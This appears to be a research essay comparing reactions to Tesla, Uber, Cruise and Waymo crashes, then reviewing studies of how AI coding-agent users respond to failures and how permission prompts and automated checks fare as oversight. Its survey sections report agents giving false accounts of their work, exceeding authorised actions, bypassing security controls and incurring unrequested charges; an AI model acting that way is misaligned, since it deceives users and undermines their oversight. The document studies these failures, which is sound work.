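The public and the authorities have treated crashes of cars that assist a driver, such as a Tesla on Autopilot, quite differently from those of driverless cars, such as Waymo's robotaxis.

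### Fear of riding in a self-driving car

AAA has surveyed Americans since 2016 about whether they would be afraid to ride in a car that drives itself. People could also answer that they would trust the car or that they weren't sure. AAA asked about a "self-driving car" at first and later about a "fully self-driving vehicle". Three crashes drew wide attention during those years:

- In May 2016, Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a lorry that was crossing the highway. It was the first known fatal Autopilot crash in the United States.
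- In March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver aboard killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.
- In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres.

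| AAA survey | Respondents | Afraid to ride | Crash since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 1,832 | 75% | |
| January 2017 | 1,012 | 78% | First fatal Autopilot crash |
| December 2017 | 1,004 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 1,014 | 73% | Uber death in Tempe |
| January 2019 | 1,008 | 71% | |
| January 2020 (new method) | 1,301 | about 60% | |
| January 2021 | — | 54% | |
| 2022 | — | 55% | |
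| January 2023 | 949 | 68% | |
| January 2024 | 1,010 | 66% | Cruise collision |
| January 2025 | 888 | 61% | |

Brown's death seems to have had little effect on public fear of self-driving cars. In March 2016, before he died, 75% of U.S. drivers were afraid of them, according to Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016). Eight months after his death, a phone survey by AAA (2017) found 78%, a difference that could easily be chance. The figure fell to 63% by the end of 2017, according to AAA's *More Americans Willing to Ride in Fully Self-Driving Cars* (2018). Hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car by then, so personal experience can't explain the fall.

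The Tempe crash, which killed Herzberg, is the clearest case of a public reaction. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) reports that 73% of people interviewed less than three weeks later were afraid of self-driving vehicles. Among millennials, who had been the quickest to accept the technology, fear rose from 49% to 64%, the largest increase of any generation. The survey can't isolate the effect of the Tempe crash, though, because a Tesla driver using Autopilot died in California five days after Herzberg.

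AAA (2019) found that 71% of drivers still had this fear ten months after the Tempe crash. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive engineering, thought that attention to incidents might be sustaining it, but also that people might be afraid of the unknown.

These surveys can't show when the fear wore off, because in 2020 AAA switched from phone interviews to a panel that answers mostly online. AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) warned against comparing the results directly with earlier ones. In April 2018, 20% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car and 7% were unsure. In January 2020, 12% said they would trust one and 28% were unsure. The share who were afraid fell, but so did the share who trusted the cars, so the lower fear figures after 2019 aren't evidence of growing acceptance. People may just find it easier to choose "unsure" on a screen than to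 say it to an interviewer.

Fear of self-driving cars didn't rise after the Cruise collision. It had already jumped from 55% to 68% in the year to January 2023. In Valdosta Today's *Fear of self-driving cars on the rise*, an AAA spokeswoman linked that jump to high-profile crashes caused by over-reliance on existing vehicle technology, which means assisted cars. Crashes of assisted cars may therefore have damaged the reputation of self-driving ones. Trust was also already too low to fall much further. Carey's *AAA: Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists as Industry Faces an Uncertain Future* reports that 66% of drivers were afraid and 25% unsure in January 2024, which leaves about 9% who trusted the cars.

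In the newer survey series, fear had fallen to 61% by January 2025. The drop since 2023 was only just larger than sampling error, and fear was still above its 2021 level of 54%. In the older phone surveys, fear fell clearly below its starting level once, at the end of 2017, and was back near that level four months later.

If people had been getting used to crashes, each one should have frightened them less than the last. The changes in fear of +3, +10 and −2 points don't show that, because the crashes were so different and the surveys came anywhere from three weeks to eight months later. Fear of riding also mostly reflects how safe people expect the cars to be, not what standard they hold the maker to.

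### More liking for assistance, less for robotaxis

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has a more consistent series, for which it asks the same questions every summer. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers licensed drivers with at least some familiarity with vehicle automation. Over those six years, these drivers came to prefer partial automation, trust it more and worry about it less. They became less comfortable with robotaxis and with privately owned cars that would drive themselves everywhere, but more comfortable with fully automated trains. Malfunction was their most common concern at every level of automation.

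Drivers became more favorable toward a product that still made mistakes and needed supervision, and experience using it may have contributed. In AAA's 2016 survey, 84% of drivers whose cars had lane-departure warnings or lane-keeping assistance trusted the feature, compared with 50% of those without it. But people who trust a feature are more likely to buy it, which could account for much of the gap.

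Experience of unreliable driver assistance may instead have made people wary of driverless cars. In 2017 Brannon told Consumer Reports that drivers may feel the assistance in their own cars doesn't work consistently enough to replace a human driver, "and they're correct". On this view, early failures taught people the technology's limits, but they still wanted it as an aid.

People seem to care a great deal about being able to step in. In AAA's 2020 survey, 72% of Americans said they would feel safer in a self-driving car if they could take control when something went wrong, and 69% would feel safer with a human backup driver. Only 47% said the same about rigorous testing and inspections. This fits the finding that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts.

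However, some of the goodwill towards assisted cars may rest on the same misunderstanding that regular users showed. AAA found in 2023 that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision.

### How safe is safe enough?

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some judged risks from self-driving cars and others judged risks from cars with human drivers. The share who accepted a risk fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, so the researchers could fit a curve for each kind of car and find the levels of self-driving and human-driving risk that people accepted equally often.

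Respondents would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half hoped the risk would be about one-hundredth of the current level. In a region where human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, that would mean 200 to 250 deaths at the tolerable risk and about 10 at the hoped-for risk.

*How safe is safe enough? Psychological mechanisms underlying extreme safety demands for self-driving cars* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies with 4,566 participants. It identifies two psychological causes of these demands, algorithm aversion and the tendency of most people to think they drive better than average. For example, a woman who believes her own crash risk is half the average would see a car that is 40% safer than the average driver as less safe than driving herself. She would want a car more than twice as safe as average before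 she let it drive.

In December 2017, 73% of American drivers told AAA that they were better than average. The physician Jonathan Slotkin argues that this illusion is delaying self-driving cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year (Slotkin, 2026, *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*). In related work, Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation found that in most of the futures they modelled, allowing self-driving cars on the road when they were only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones (*The Enemy of Good*, 2017).

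Waymo, at least, seems to have met the lower of the two standards that Liu and colleagues found. Kusano and colleagues, who are researchers at the company, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless service with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The cars were more than six times as safe as human drivers by this measure, although deaths were too rare to compare. Most Americans are still uncomfortable with driverless cars. They may not know the figures, may not believe a company's own research, or may be comparing the car with an idealised view of their own driving.

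These experiments measured people's standard for automated drivers only once, so they can't show whether experience changes it. They do suggest that people began with a harsher standard for automated drivers than for human ones and weren't ready to excuse the early failures of automated cars.

### Blaming the nearest person

People who demand a lot from a company can still treat it leniently after a crash if they blame someone else. Awad and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, using hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine.

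In a study by Awad and colleagues, when only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. They blamed the machine less when it shared control with a human and both made mistakes. The researchers concluded that the public may under-react to faults in automated cars, so leaving safety standards to juries could fail.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over the system. She calls the human's position in such cases a *moral crumple zone* because it protects the reputation of the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

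The Tempe crash partly fits this description. An attentive driver could probably have prevented it, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. But Uber had given one person the monotonous job of watching a machine, which people do badly in laboratory studies. Federal crash investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and they criticised Uber for poor oversight of its safety drivers. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

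AI companies that ask users to approve each action may create the same arrangement. If an agent deletes the wrong files after its user clicked "allow", other people may blame the user. The company would then escape criticism even though no one had become more tolerant of the failure.

### Slow on assisted cars, fast on driverless ones

The authorities took more than seven years to force a broad change to Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation soon after Brown's death and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. It also reported that the crash rate of Tesla's cars had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla introduced automated steering. A consulting firm, Quality Control Systems, later obtained the data and found that the mileage records for most of the cars were incomplete.

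The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order changes, took a stricter view. In September 2017 it blamed the lorry driver for not giving way and Brown for relying too much on the automation, but also said Autopilot's design had let him stop paying attention for long periods. It recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they are designed for.

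NHTSA began investigating Autopilot again in August 2021, after eleven crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings. Four months later NHTSA reported that foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to have contributed to at least 13 fatal crashes. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing and owners could reverse part of it.

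Regulators treated Cruise very differently. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after the San Francisco collision, saying that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company later admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

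The contrast is partly legal, because California can suspend a permit quickly, while NHTSA has to build a case that a car has a defect. Cruise's suspected dishonesty also made its position worse. But a driverless taxi also has no driver to take the blame, so responsibility falls on the company straight away. This suggests that failures by an agent that needs approval for every step will create pressure for reform more slowly than failures by one that works alone.

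California officials distinguished between companies rather than punishing the whole industry. They let Waymo keep operating and, in March 2024, allowed it to expand to Los Angeles. Ordinary people, by contrast, may judge one algorithm by another's mistakes.

Since then, governments have loosened some rules and tightened others. In 2025 NHTSA relaxed some of the crash-reporting requirements it had introduced in 2021. The same year, Texas passed a law requiring driverless operators to get state authorisation, which it hadn't required before. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

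### The Florida verdict against Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, neither of whom had chosen to use Autopilot.

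In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, as the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 reports in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). Tesla had argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame, partly because he had been pressing the accelerator. In 2023 the company had won two jury trials in California over Autopilot crashes.

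The verdict partly supports Awad and colleagues' prediction, since the jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver. But it also shows the prediction's limits, because a jury that mainly blames the driver can still punish the company heavily. Punitive damages depend on how badly jurors think the company behaved. Jurors also spend weeks hearing about the company's design and marketing decisions, while participants in an experiment read a short description.

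Tesla appealed. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million based on Tesla's $43 million. They argued that very large awards discourage innovations that benefit society.

A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor could bring it back. Efforts like this are a reason not to treat looser rules as a sign of public tolerance. A Tampa Bay Times investigation, cited by 凤凰网科技, found that the Florida attorney general's fundraising committee had received $25,000 from a political committee linked to one of Tesla's lobbying firms. The firm has many clients, and nobody has shown that the money was connected to Tesla.

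Tesla buyers have also sued the company, accusing it of deceiving them about its cars' ability to drive themselves, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Tesla argues that they can't sue as a group because nothing proves that they all saw the allegedly deceptive statement. If these buyers had lowered their expectations to match the cars they got, they would have had little reason to sue.

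The standard applied to makers of assisted cars took years to tighten. In 2017 regulators closed an investigation into a fatal crash, and by 2025 another fatal crash had led to a nine-figure verdict. This tightening is the opposite of what the tolerance chain predicts. But the delay was long enough for Tesla to sell about two million cars before the recall, and the appeals court could still reduce or cancel the damages.

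### Cities with working robotaxis

People in a few American cities now see driverless cars every day, and sometimes see them fail. In October 2025 a Waymo car killed KitKat, a well-known shop cat in San Francisco, and a city supervisor called for local voters to have a say in whether robotaxis could operate. State agencies hold that power in California, so the city could not ban the cars. That December a power cut left Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights, blocking streets, and the company paused its service.

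The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses about 20 times in a few months. It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while buses were picking up and dropping off children, but Waymo declined. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, but its cars continued to pass stopped buses. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

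None of these failures was nearly as severe as the Cruise collision, but officials pressed for fixes each time, and local people didn't seem to treat the failures as routine. *Poll: Texans support autonomous vehicles, but want stronger safety standards* (Ardary, 2026) reports that Texans supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted more accountability from the companies.

The best sign that reliable service increases public support comes from San Francisco. GrowSF, a local political group that favours robotaxis, found that 44% of voters supported them in 2023 and 67% did in July 2025. Between the two polls, Cruise left the city and Waymo opened its service to everyone there. The 23-point rise in support was more than twice the national rise in fear after the Tempe crash, though the local and national surveys asked different questions.

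Voters were judging a different and probably better set of cars, because the company with the worst record had gone, so their opinion didn't reflect tolerance of failure. The same could happen with AI agents if unreliable ones disappear and people judge the ones that remain.

However, having the cars nearby isn't enough to make people consider them safe. Waymo had been open to all customers in Los Angeles County since late 2024, but *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that in a survey of 1,280 residents between February and May 2026, only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year. Just 9% considered them safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. But among women, 21% rated driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for ordinary ride-hailing. Some people may therefore choose a driverless taxi even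 though they worry more about a crash, because they worry less about harassment or crime.

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who hadn't (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Much of this gap could exist because people who are already comfortable are more likely to take rides. To find out how much a ride changes people's minds, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after their first ride, and preferably give free rides to a random sample.

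Even if riding in a driverless car caused the whole gap in comfort, it would have raised the national figure by only about two percentage points so far, because only 5% of Americans had ridden in one. Overall, 71% said they would be uncomfortable. Most Americans still learn about driverless cars mainly from news reports, which cover crashes more than uneventful journeys.

Broderick (2026), in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, reports that the public may be warming to robotaxis. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found in its 2026 data that Americans' impression of Waymo had worsened while their willingness to consider using it had grown.

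## How people who already use agents respond to failures

Many programmers now work with an AI agent every day, so researchers can study how people respond when agents fail in ordinary use. The evidence comes from forum posts, surveys, interviews, experiments and companies' usage records. Nearly all of it is about people who kept using AI, and most of the agent users among them write software.

### The failures that users report

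For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Shravika Mittal and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Microsoft collected 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The posts came from eight forums about AI, with coding forums among the largest. The researchers looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't want or expect, and excluded cases in which it wasn't capable of the task. A language model found 4,367 posts that described at least one such failure.

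The researchers sorted the failures into 23 kinds. The most common complaint, at 15.4% of the reports, was that an agent kept running without making progress. The next most common complaints were about agents ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from an agreed plan (11.5%) and giving a false account of what they had done (10.3%). Only 1.3% of the reports were about agents bypassing security controls.

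Complaints about agents not following instructions or plans fell from 31% of the reports to 21% over the eighteen months. Users may have got used to agents ignoring them, but the fall is weak evidence of this because newer models also follow instructions better. Mittal and colleagues suggest that users responded to this improvement by handing over larger tasks, on which agents could waste more time and money. Complaints about such waste rose, and that alone would lower the share of complaints about everything else.

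### Milder ratings from people with experience

In July and August 2026, the same researchers surveyed 73 people who often delegated tasks to agents. Nearly half worked in software engineering and about a third in research. Each participant read five short scenarios, each about a different one of the 23 kinds of failure, and said whether they had ever experienced that kind. In 187 of the 365 resulting sets of ratings, the participant had experienced the failure. In 114 they hadn't but found it plausible, and in 64 they thought it wouldn't happen in their work.

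People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less severe, on a five-point scale, than people who only found it plausible. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar tasks again. Mittal and colleagues compare this to the description–experience gap seen in experiments with gambles.

However, the two groups weren't rating the same events. Participants with experience rated the most recent incident they could remember, while the others rated how serious such a failure would be if it happened to them. They had just read a scenario, and some were alarming, such as one in which an agent departed from its plan and wiped a company's entire live database. An experienced participant rating the same kind of failure might have been remembering an agent that skipped a minor step. The experienced group could therefore have given milder ratings even if experience had changed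 nobody's judgement.

Users may also seem more patient than they are because they forget failures. Before showing any scenarios, the researchers asked participants to describe a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind under study. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated that failure said they had experienced it. If people forget small failures this easily, surveys that rely on memory will miss many of them.

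### When the disappointed users have left

The researchers recruited only people who already used agents frequently, which excluded anyone who had given up on agents after a failure. This survivor selection can reverse the direction of a survey's result.

Suppose 100 users have an average willingness to delegate of 3.0 on a five-point scale. After their agent fails, half drop to 1.5 and quit, and the other half rise to 3.5, perhaps because they recovered easily from the failure. A survey of the 50 who remain would find an average of 3.5, so the failure would seem to have made people more willing to delegate, even though the average for all 100 fell to 2.5.

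Survivor selection can also create a gap even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 50 patient users have a willingness of 4.0, 50 impatient users have a willingness of 2.0, and the impatient ones quit as soon as they experience a serious failure. Current users who have experienced a serious failure will then average 4.0, while those who haven't, if they are an even mix of both types, will average 3.0. This 1-point gap is larger than the 0.87-point gap in the survey.

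The survey is partly protected against this problem because each participant rated five kinds of failure, and the statistical model accounted for some people being more lenient overall. But people may be lenient about some failures and not others. Someone who tolerates wasted time but not a bypassed security control would quit only after a bypass, so the people left to rate that failure from experience would be those who had minded it least.

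Nobody has published a count of how many people quit agents because of failures, but novices may give up more easily than other users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. When a session ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, people who appeared to be novices at the task abandoned the session 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

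Someone who abandons a session may keep using the agent, and a novice at one task may have used it for months. But if people who abandon sessions are also more likely to stop using the agent, its long-term users will increasingly be people who know how to rescue a failed task.

### Learning to work around failures

The other explanation for the milder ratings is that experienced users have learned how to repair the damage, so a failure really is less serious for them. In the troubled Claude Code sessions, experts achieved at least part of what they wanted about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for novices.

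One of Mittal and colleagues' participants described an agent that had changed more than it was supposed to. The participant discarded all its changes and redid the work by hand. From then on, they spelled out the limits of each task and reviewed every change themselves instead of trusting the agent's summary. They rated the failure only "slightly serious" and said they were somewhat likely to delegate again. The low severity rating doesn't reflect how much extra work the failure caused or how much more strictly this user supervised agents afterward.

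Other participants made similar changes. Clearer instructions were the most common long-term fix, at 36% of those described. People who had experienced a failure tended to suggest better instructions or more checking, while people who had only imagined one were more likely to suggest restricting what the agent could do. Experienced users may have learned that tight restrictions get in the way of the work, or they may have become too relaxed about what an agent can access.

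Ma and colleagues found that users of the open-source agent OpenClaw also adapted after failures, by switching to a different underlying model, running the agent somewhere else or giving it less ambitious tasks. One user who had helped others repair their setups observed that the setups that lasted belonged to people who could explain in one sentence what their agent did. Another user downgraded and decided to wait for the product to improve.

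Workarounds mainly help with failures that repeat. A user can learn to tell an agent which folders to leave alone, but can't write an instruction to prevent a mistake nobody has anticipated. Workarounds also shift work from the company to the customer, who may still think the company should have fixed the problem.

### Benefits that outweigh errors

Users may also tolerate errors because they value the rest of the product so much. Beacock and colleagues found this among people who felt that chatbots had made them more capable. Between April and July 2025, the researchers visited daily users at home or work for about two hours each and had most of them record examples of their AI use beforehand.

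The users were patient with failures only under certain conditions. Teddy, an American salesman who had built his own AI tools, would accept a small chance of a wrong answer if a mistake would do little harm. When ChatGPT got stuck on a task, he switched to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which solved it at once. Failures like this can lose a company customers, even though Teddy would still appear in a survey as a daily AI user.

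The clearest hint of a lower standard comes from Sal, the medical student who said he had never trusted his chatbot. "It isn't supposed to be reliable," he told the researchers. He may have meant only that he predicted errors, or that the company didn't owe him accuracy. Even if he meant the latter, he was talking about a chatbot that gives investment advice, and he might hold an agent that could invest his money to a stricter standard.

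Some users blamed themselves instead of the product. Lila, an American who used ChatGPT to improve her work emails, often got stuck revising the same draft and then berated herself for wasting time. An OpenClaw user described by Ma and colleagues concluded that he must have set up the agent incorrectly when it kept asking permission for things he had already told it to do. People who blame themselves are unlikely to demand much from the maker, but they haven't decided that the product is good enough.

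Google, which funded the ethnography and employs several of its authors, has a commercial interest in the finding that errors don't put people off. The researchers chose keen adopters, nearly all of whom used chatbots rather than agents.

Most of these enthusiasts were nonetheless very sceptical about AI's effects on society, and some feared becoming dependent on it but didn't plan to use it less. Their behaviour as customers was therefore a poor guide to how they might vote on rules for AI.

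### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Usage records show what people did and don't depend on their memories. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked its user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of their sessions. People who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

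Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a sign of growing trust, but adds that some users may have been changing a default they didn't like as they got to know the product. Survivor selection could also explain the rise. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. If all 20 auto-approvers stay for 750 sessions but only 30 of the others do, auto-approvers will make up 40% of the veterans even though nobody changed their habits. The veterans are also an unusual group, because the data covered only people who signed up since September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by February 2026 was using the agent about five times a day.

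Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's stop. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The technology site The Decoder, however, summarized the same data as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

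Part of the increase may come from how the product works. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, whereas a user who auto-approves has to interrupt the agent. Users also interrupt for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical information or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. The records don't include how many mistakes users failed to interrupt, so we can't tell from them whether experienced users supervised the agent adequately.

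Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff seem to have stepped in less because the agent had improved and earned their trust.

### Approving prompts without reading them

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a figure of 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

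A 97% approval rate could still reflect careful review. If 99% of an agent's requests are harmless, a user who reads every one carefully should approve about 99% of them. Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before it started work, so they were willing to disagree with it. Plans are easier to disagree with, since a safe plan may still not be what the user wants. They also appear less often and involve decisions that users care about.

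Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode.

The Reddit posts about OpenClaw help explain why. For each post, Ma and colleagues recorded whether the user described something they valued, such as reliability or control, as supported or undermined. Of the posts about getting tasks done, 68% were favourable, compared with only 29% of those about supervising the agent. Users objected less to having a say than to having to answer the agent during a task, especially about a step they had already approved. One user found a good compromise by letting the agent work freely but requiring human approval before it sent anything. This left fewer actions to supervise but kept a check on a step that was hard to undo.

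### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study of how carefully people read permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that it would have allowed.

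Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, so it benefited if manual approval looked bad. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they would lose nothing if a command deleted everything, so the experiment probably underestimates how carefully people protect their own work. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

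Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result still suggests that manual approval often fails outside the laboratory too.

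The testers' poor performance is not evidence that they tolerated dangerous commands. Someone who approves a deletion without reading the prompt hasn't decided that the deletion is acceptable, and might be furious to discover what happened.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

Some users say that a failure makes them start paying attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one of the 12 people interviewed said that an AI's reference to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The researchers then tested how long this effect lasts.

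Thirty-six people with basic or better Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that the automatic checks caught in two others, and contained an error that the checks missed in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

Participants found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 attempts. They succeeded in 12 of 24 attempts when the task with the hidden error came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 attempts came from just six people, and some hidden errors were much harder to find than others, so this evidence is only suggestive. But it fits the idea that one success can be enough to make people relax again.

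The result contrasts with the Berlin experiments, in which students kept checking an aid's diagnoses for up to two hours after one failure. The Berlin students knew which readings to check, whereas the programmers had to work out what might be wrong. In 65 of the 71 attempts, the programmers did at least one check beyond the required one, but many of these checks could not have revealed the error. Some just reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work.

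People who missed the error were usually confident in the code, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Experienced users may therefore stay calm partly because they don't notice what goes wrong.

Feedback may have helped people fix hidden errors. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants whether their solutions had worked. The share of hidden errors that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice could account for some of the improvement, but one participant said that learning about an unnoticed failure had made them check more thoroughly.

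### Telling tolerance from habit, fatigue and earned trust

People might check an agent less for several reasons, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What has changed | What researchers would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Earned trust | The agent fails less often | Checking falls when a better version arrives, but not while the version stays the same |
| Habit | The user approves without making a decision | Checking improves when prompts are rare or look different |
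| Fatigue | The user's attention has run down | Checking recovers after a break |
| Tolerance | The user notices the failure and minds it less | The user objects less when the same failure happens again |

Habit or fatigue could explain why the paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Researchers could distinguish the two by bringing the testers back the next morning and checking whether they caught dangerous commands at the original rate. Anthropic's staff intervened less over time, most likely because the agent had earned their trust, although they were also gaining practice. Experienced users' auto-approval could reflect habit, fatigue, trust or practice, or the less tolerant users may have stopped using agents.

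Showing users fewer, better-chosen prompts may help with habit and fatigue, but it would do little about tolerance, because a tolerant user understands the prompt and accepts the risk.

People would probably have started checking agents less even if the first agents had been excellent, because habit, fatigue and earned trust don't require early failures. Habit develops because nearly every request they review turns out to be harmless, and earned trust develops because the agent succeeds. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described examining an AI's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it was clearly doing a good job.

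The ratings from Mittal and colleagues' survey come closest to showing that experiencing failures makes people more tolerant of them. But to show this, the researchers would have needed to ask the same people about the same failure before and after they experienced it, and to follow those who stopped using agents.

### Failures that experienced users still reject

Frequent users still take some failures seriously. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, bypassing security controls had an average severity of 4.24 out of 5, while an agent being wrong about which tools it had averaged only 1.83. Bypassing security also deterred users most from delegating again, with an average willingness of 2.14.

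Users can be dissatisfied when an agent does more than they authorised, even if the result is correct. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, calls this *delegation regret*. The students' trust varied from task to task, and they were most likely to withdraw it when an action was irreversible and visible to other people. For example, a student might let an agent rewrite their notes unsupervised but never let it email their professor.

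OpenClaw users raised similar objections about money. Ma and colleagues found that they complained less about high prices than about paying for things they hadn't requested. One user discovered that the agent was running up charges by checking 48 times a day whether it had anything to do. These complaints come closest to evidence about users' standards, because people were objecting to how the agent behaved, not just reporting that it had failed.

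But users can object only to failures they notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, Mittal and colleagues found that the ones people considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to spot. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated security bypasses said an agent had ever done this to them, and some of the other 12 may have experienced it without knowing.

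## What surveys say about letting agents act unsupervised

Usage records and interviews mostly cover people who chose agents and kept using them, while opinion surveys also include people who gave up on agents or never tried one. But most survey questions about agents are new, so they can show what people in 2026 say they would let agents do unsupervised, but not whether those views have changed.

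### What people would let AI do alone

Four surveys from 2026 asked about particular actions. In *One in five American adults under 30*, the polling company YouGov reports asking 1,126 adult citizens in late June what they would let AI do "without human review or oversight". Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, report a January online survey of 25,590 consumers in 16 countries by their employer, the consulting firm Accenture. Bacudo (2026), in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, describes a November survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, which sells fraud prevention. EMARKETER's *Brands have a bigger AI opportunity in discovery than transactions* gives American figures from the e-commerce company ESW.

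| What the AI would do | Response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | 47% trust it | EMARKETER |
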